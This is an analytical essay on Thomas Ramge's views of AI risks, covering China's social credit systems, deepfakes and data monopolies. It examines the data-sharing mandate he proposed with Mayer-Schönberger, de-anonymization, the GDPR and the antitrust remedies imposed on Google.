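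China has no national social credit score. *Chinas Sozialkreditsysteme* recounts that the central government never adopted one of the private AI companies' scoring models for the whole country, although observers had expected it to. Instead, China has a patchwork of court blacklists, compliance records for companies, local points schemes and commercial scores. The blacklists can bar people who refuse to pay court-ordered debts from flights and fast trains.

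Survey evidence partly supports Ramge on public acceptance. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese internet users and found that about 80% approved of social credit systems, though many knew them mainly from commercial apps. But *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) found that students' support dropped when they learned that the state could use the system for repression, so approval that depends on people not knowing this is poor evidence of consent.

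Specialists disagree about how much the Western misunderstanding of China's social credit system matters. Daum argues in *Untrustworthy* that projecting hypothetical fears onto China causes more confusion than clarity. Verfassungsblog's *Seeing Like an Authoritarian State* replies, in effect, that it is perhaps amoral to treat social credit as a technocratic project separate from the regime that created it. Both points can be true, since Ramge is wrong about the system but right about the state behind it.

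Ramge would have done better to use China's surveillance of its population, especially in Xinjiang, as his example. According to Dobson's summary in *The Mandarin in the Machine*, the reporters Josh Chin and Liza Lin describe in their book *Surveillance State* how mass data collection that feeds AI has replaced workplace informants and spying neighbours. Chin and Lin also found the mixture of reward and threat that Ramge describes. In The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, they say that the same surveillance offers citizens a safer and more convenient life.

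### Who restrains the government?

Governments can regulate companies, Ramge told The Experiment, but "that doesn't work the other way around". In a liberal democracy, he relies on citizens and on strong constitutional institutions that protect individual rights. He also warns that populist movements could use AI to move a democracy towards autocracy.

Courts have sometimes done what Ramge hopes for. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined citizens' records to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Legislators can bind governments too. The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities and companies, but it exempts national security, where citizens are least able to see what the state is doing. Ramge offers a way to keep a democracy from misusing AI, but no remedy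 for a dictatorship that already misuses it, as in Xinjiang, where people have no independent court to turn to.

### Will people learn to distrust deepfakes?

Ramge's worst AI nightmare is mass manipulation, but in the 2023 podcast he was relaxed about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI. He said that people quickly learn not to believe them and that their effect soon wears off. He compared them with spam, which had made up 80% of email until technical solutions reduced it.

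The comparison weakens Ramge's argument, because filters provided most of that protection and people's scepticism rather little. Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, who had learned to distrust email, received a message about a secret payment and suspected fraud. A video call with what looked like his colleagues, all of them deepfakes, overcame his doubts, and he paid out about 25 million dollars.

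Ramge is partly right that people become suspicious. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), a political deepfake left more British viewers uncertain than deceived, but the uncertainty also lowered their trust in news on social media. If people learn to doubt every recording, a politician filmed taking a bribe can call the video a fake, and more of them will believe him.

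## Data monopolies and the proposal to make large firms share data

Ramge's most detailed proposal concerns data monopolies, which he lists first among the dangers of weak AI. In *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, he and Mayer-Schönberger called for a progressive data-sharing mandate. A firm above a set market share would have to give competitors a random, anonymised portion of its data, and the portion would grow with its market share. Ramge repeated the idea a year later in *Who's Afraid of AI?*

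### Scale, network and feedback effects

Large firms have long had two advantages over small ones. Through the scale effect, each unit gets cheaper as output grows, as Ford's Model T did. Through the network effect, a service such as the telephone becomes more useful as more people join it. Li (2018), in *Book review*, relays the distinction between these two effects and the newer feedback effect, which improves the product itself.

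Mayer-Schönberger's best example, in his IMF essay *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025), is Google's spellchecker. About twenty years ago Google trained it on the typing errors of billions of users, and no competitor had comparable data. A better spellchecker attracts more users, whose errors improve it further.

Innovation eased economists' worries about the two older effects because newcomers kept displacing the leaders, as Google did Yahoo and Facebook did MySpace. Mayer-Schönberger's explanation in *Regulating the Feedback Effect* is that no firm, however large, could monopolise the human capacity for ideas. But if improvements come from machines that learn from feedback data, the firm with the most customers also has the most data for the next improvement, so innovation strengthens the leader instead of threatening it. Ramge expects newcomers to beat the leaders only in exceptional cases.

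The search market fits this best. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly there. He found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in over 17 years.

The claim is too strong as a general law. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge themselves accept that each new data point improves an algorithm less than the one before. A leading firm's advantage should therefore shrink for common requests and last mainly for rare ones, which a small competitor may never see. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT without owning a search engine or a social network.

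### One assistant for everyone

*Reinventing Capitalism* is mostly optimistic. Its authors think that prices are a crude way to communicate because they reduce everything a buyer wants to one number. A shop that fails to sell a frying pan doesn't learn whether the customer disliked the price or the coating. Markets rich in data can match people with products on many features at once, with the help of decision assistants (software that recommends or filters options). About a third of Amazon's retail sales reportedly follow its assistant's advice.

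Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge worry that everyone will end up with the same assistant. In an ordinary market, a buyer who makes a mistake harms mainly himself. If Amazon's recommendation engine has a hidden fault, millions of people make the same mistake at once. Mayer-Schönberger compares this to learning that your car has a defective brake and that every other car has the same one. He calls such an assistant a single point of failure, and the fault could bring down the company as well as its customers. He and Ramge see a resemblance to central planning, although the company never set out to plan an economy. Competition law offers little protection, because all this can happen without anyone breaking the law.

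The mechanism is plausible, but the disasters the authors describe are hypothetical. Their real example is Google, which the European Commission fined 2.4 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and that was manipulation rather than accidental breakdown.

### How the mandate would work

In *A Big Choice for Big Tech* (2018), Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge propose a data-sharing mandate for any company that systematically collects and analyses data and has more than, say, 10% of its market. The company would remove personal identifiers and add notes on what the data are and where they came from. Random selection would stop the company from handing over only useless records. Recipients could not pass the data on to third parties. Regulators would assess market shares and enforce access if necessary, but they would not run the exchange.

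The proposal sets no formula for how much a firm must share, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose three firms hold 40, 30 and 5 million records and have market shares of 40%, 30% and 5%. Each firm above the threshold shares a percentage of its records equal to its market share. The largest shares 40% of its 40 million records, which is 16 million, and the second shares 30% of its 30 million, which is 9 million. The smallest is below the threshold and shares nothing. The firms share copies, so none of them loses any records.

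| Market share | Records before | Records received | Records after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 million | 9 million | 49 million |
| 30% | 30 million | 16 million | 46 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 25 million | 30 million |

The largest firm starts with eight times as many records as the smallest and ends with about 1.6 times as many. Diminishing returns narrow the gap further. If a system's error falls with the square root of the number of records, as in simple sampling, the smallest firm's error drops by 59% and the largest firm's by only 10%. A far smaller share might be enough. Mayer-Schönberger told Clark, in *Progress?*, that small companies could build great products with 5% or 10% of a large platform's data. At 10% from each large firm, the smallest firm would grow from 5 to 12 million records.

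The example also shows a weakness in the argument about systemic failure. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge expect random selection to protect the market because each competitor would train its assistant on slightly different data. But large random samples from the same source contain nearly the same patterns. If Amazon has steered its customers towards its own batteries, every sample will include customers who bought them. Five-sixths of the smallest firm's records now come from its two big competitors, so it may well learn their biases along with their insights. Any real diversity would have to come from the firms' own data and methods.

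Reviewers differed on how finished the proposal was. The IMF review *From Money to Data* called the ideas on data oligopolies thoughtful but faulted the book for a Western bias. Li complained that the book did not explain how its proposals would work in practice or deal with interoperability (whether one firm's systems can use another's data).

### Are anonymous data anonymous?

Ramge wrote in 2019 that firms would share data within the limits of privacy regulations, and therefore mostly in anonymised form. Netflix did something similar in 2006, when it published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 randomly chosen subscribers, without their names, and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation system. The winning team improved the accuracy of predictions by 10%, so outsiders can do useful things with a company's feedback data.

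Outsiders could also identify the subscribers. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that eight of a subscriber's film ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Someone could learn much of this from a casual conversation about films. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit.

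Removing "obvious personal identifiers", as the 2018 essay proposes, is therefore not enough. A firm could make people harder to recognise by sharing scattered purchases instead of whole customer histories. But a recommendation engine learns from those histories, which show, for example, that the person who bought a pan later bought the lid. The essay doesn't specify whether the random draw would pick purchases or people, and much of the proposal's value and risk depends on that choice.

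Mayer-Schönberger concedes that depersonalising data takes skill and effort. He points out that many data, such as jet engine vibrations, are not about people, and he has hopes for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. A competitor could then train a system without seeing the records. Someone would still have to check that the finished system does not reveal them, and regulators would have more to do than the authors intend.

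### Breakups and consent

Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge argue against the usual remedy for an overly powerful firm, which is to split it up. If Amazon's recommendation tool became a separate company, they say, it would lose the marketplace data that make it good, and its competitors still wouldn't have those data. In Clark's interview, Mayer-Schönberger compares breakups to cutting heads off the hydra and says AT&T grew back after the American government divided it in the 1980s.

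This is a good argument against a breakup alone, but it is less convincing against a breakup combined with a data-sharing mandate, since the separated tool could then get marketplace data like any other competitor. The tool would also have no reason to favour Amazon's own products. Ramge seems less opposed to breakups when he speaks for himself. In the 2023 bpb podcast, he said the state should break up monopolies or make their data available to others.

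The two authors also doubt that privacy law can restrain large firms by requiring them to ask users for consent. Most people just click "OK". Mayer-Schönberger sees a collective action problem in which everyone waits for others to act, because managing their data would take each person time and bring only a small personal benefit. He told Clark that nobody takes a chemistry lab to the supermarket, because shoppers assume that an agency has tested the food.

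More competition might not protect people either. The Institute for New Economic Thinking published Maurice Stucke's objection, from his book *Breaking Away*, that rivals may compete to exploit users by finding better ways to addict and manipulate them. Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger expect new assistants to represent consumers more honestly than today's, which they see as salespeople in disguise. A start-up could use shared data to build such an assistant, but it could equally build one that sells more cunningly, and the mandate has no rule that favours the honest one.

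### *Access Rules*

In *Access Rules*, which they wrote during the pandemic, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge want much more than fair competition between shops. The book opens with Google and Apple refusing, on privacy grounds, to give American health authorities location and contact-tracing data. They regard the refusal as, in practice, a veto over the flow of information in a democracy. They now want large platforms to open their data to scientists and citizens as well as start-ups, and to do so before harm occurs.

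According to *Opening the Gates*, Alisha Saxena's review in GPPR, the mandate would cover all data that are not legally confidential. Only large companies would be required to share their data, but a small company that asked for data would have to offer its own in return. A company that broke the rules would lose access to everyone else's data. An essay in Time makes a similar case with examples: data from Tesla's sensors could show which stretches of road are dangerous, and pooled genetic and environmental data could help researchers understand Alzheimer's.

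These aims are attractive, but they need different data. A genetic record identifies a person and partly identifies their relatives, so a general presumption in favour of access is much harder to defend there than for an anonymous count of hard braking at a junction. The authors' favourite precedents are President Reagan's opening of the GPS signal to civilians and the requirement that AT&T license its transistor patents for free in the 1950s. These are easy cases because neither involved personal data.

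*Access Rules* is also much harsher about the GDPR, the European Union's 2018 data protection law. In a 2018 essay, the two authors had given the law some credit for letting people move their data from one company to another, because its aim was similar to theirs. Ramge's 2019 book treated privacy rules as a condition for sharing. By 2022 the two were calling the GDPR "an act of legal disempowerment" (quoted in Timcke's 2025 review). They complained that it does nothing about concentrated information and makes people too cautious to use data.

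They have a point about consent, but the supermarket comparison supports stricter inspection rather than weaker privacy law. Czarnocki (2025), in *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, has a similar worry about powerful firms and proposes to rebuild the GDPR around a duty of loyalty, which would require anyone who processes personal data to act in the best interests of the people affected. That would at least address Ramge's question about whose interests assistants serve. The data-sharing mandate also needs a strong privacy law, because otherwise nothing would deter recipients from re-identifying people in the shared data.

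### Who runs the platform

Evgeny Morozov (2019), in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, attacks *Reinventing Capitalism* from the left and rejects its thesis that data will replace money as the organising principle of markets. He argues that firms that depend on data face the same pressure to compete and accumulate as the banks they are supposed to displace, and that the banks are spending billions on technology themselves. He agrees with the book that feedback data will be a political battleground, but he thinks it matters at least as much who owns and operates the "feedback infrastructure" that produces the data.

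Amazon can show two groups of shoppers the same goods in a different order and see which group buys more. A competitor with a copy of the sales records can study the result, but it can't run the next experiment and depends on Amazon for fresh data. When Google bought the flight-data company ITA in 2011, the American government made it give competitors access for five years. Google ended the access the day that requirement expired, as Mayer-Schönberger confirmed to Clark.

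Even the AT&T precedent partly supports Morozov. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) found that the free patents led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. It found no effect within that industry, where AT&T's Bell System could still shut competitors out. The patents helped newcomers that had a market to sell in, which suggests that shared data would now do more for a firm with its own customers than for one that has to reach them through a platform such as Amazon or Apple.

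### Data or computing power?

In *Access Rules*, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge argue that data is the scarce resource for newcomers. Cloud services have made computing cheap, they say, and the important algorithms are public. They also dismiss the brilliance of Big Tech's data scientists as largely a story the companies tell about themselves.

Timcke asks whether large language models have made this analysis out of date. If the real barrier is the computing power needed to train a model, access to data won't help a newcomer much, and old data may lose strategic value once a model has learned from them. Capital spending supports his view that the barrier is large, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres. A start-up given a free sample of shopping records would still be far from able to train a leading model.

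The model rankings of 2026 are also evidence against the view that user data decide who wins. Meta has the data of billions of Facebook and Instagram users, yet its models trail those of Anthropic, which has no social network. Records of which photos people like probably don't help much in teaching a model to write software.

Meta also has plenty of computing power, so the same ranking is evidence against treating computing power, instead of data, as the deciding factor. Research skill and training methods probably explain much of the difference, but *Access Rules* treats them as a smokescreen.

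The feedback effect could still return with AI coding tools, because programmers produce feedback data when they accept or reject a model's code, and the AI companies with the most users get the most of it. A mandate to share such data would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI rather than Meta. Timcke's objection is much weaker for search and online shopping, where firms improve their products with records of what customers did. Mayer-Schönberger now grants that AI needs masses of processing power as well as data, and notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon dominate AI computing capacity. He still expects the most from access to data, and says little about how smaller firms would get the computers.

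### Germany, Brussels and Washington

The proposal found political support quickly. Andrea Nahles, then leader of Germany's Social Democrats, called for a "data-for-all" law to help the country's many small and medium-sized firms. Austria's government took up the idea during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2018. Nahles resigned in 2019, and Germany never passed her law. A 2021 reform of German competition law, however, lets a firm that depends on another's data demand access for a reasonable payment, but the firm has to prove its dependence in each case.

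The European Union has gone further, though only for search. Since March 2024, Article 6(11) of its Digital Markets Act has required Google to give competing search engines data on what people search for, see and click, on fair terms and with personal data anonymised. Unlike Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger's mandate, the article has no sliding scale and allows Google to charge.

Google's first offer left out rare searches to protect privacy. Its competitor DuckDuckGo complained that this removed about 99% of queries, including the ones a small search engine most needs. Timcke criticises *Access Rules* for saying too little about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who regulate it. The dispute over rare searches shows that a company can gain a lot from a technical detail even without such influence, since the privacy concern is real and Google knows the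 data best. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must anonymise the data, on what terms it must share them, and whether AI chatbot providers may also receive them.

In September 2025, Judge Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, as a remedy for its search monopoly in the United States. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The ruling is close to what Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger recommended in 2018, when they preferred shared data to breakups. But Mehta acted only after years of litigation over illegal conduct, whereas their mandate would apply to any large firm without proof of wrongdoing. Google appealed in January 2026. Even if the order survives, it lasts only six years, and Google could then restrict access, as it did with ITA's flight-search software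 after an earlier order expired.
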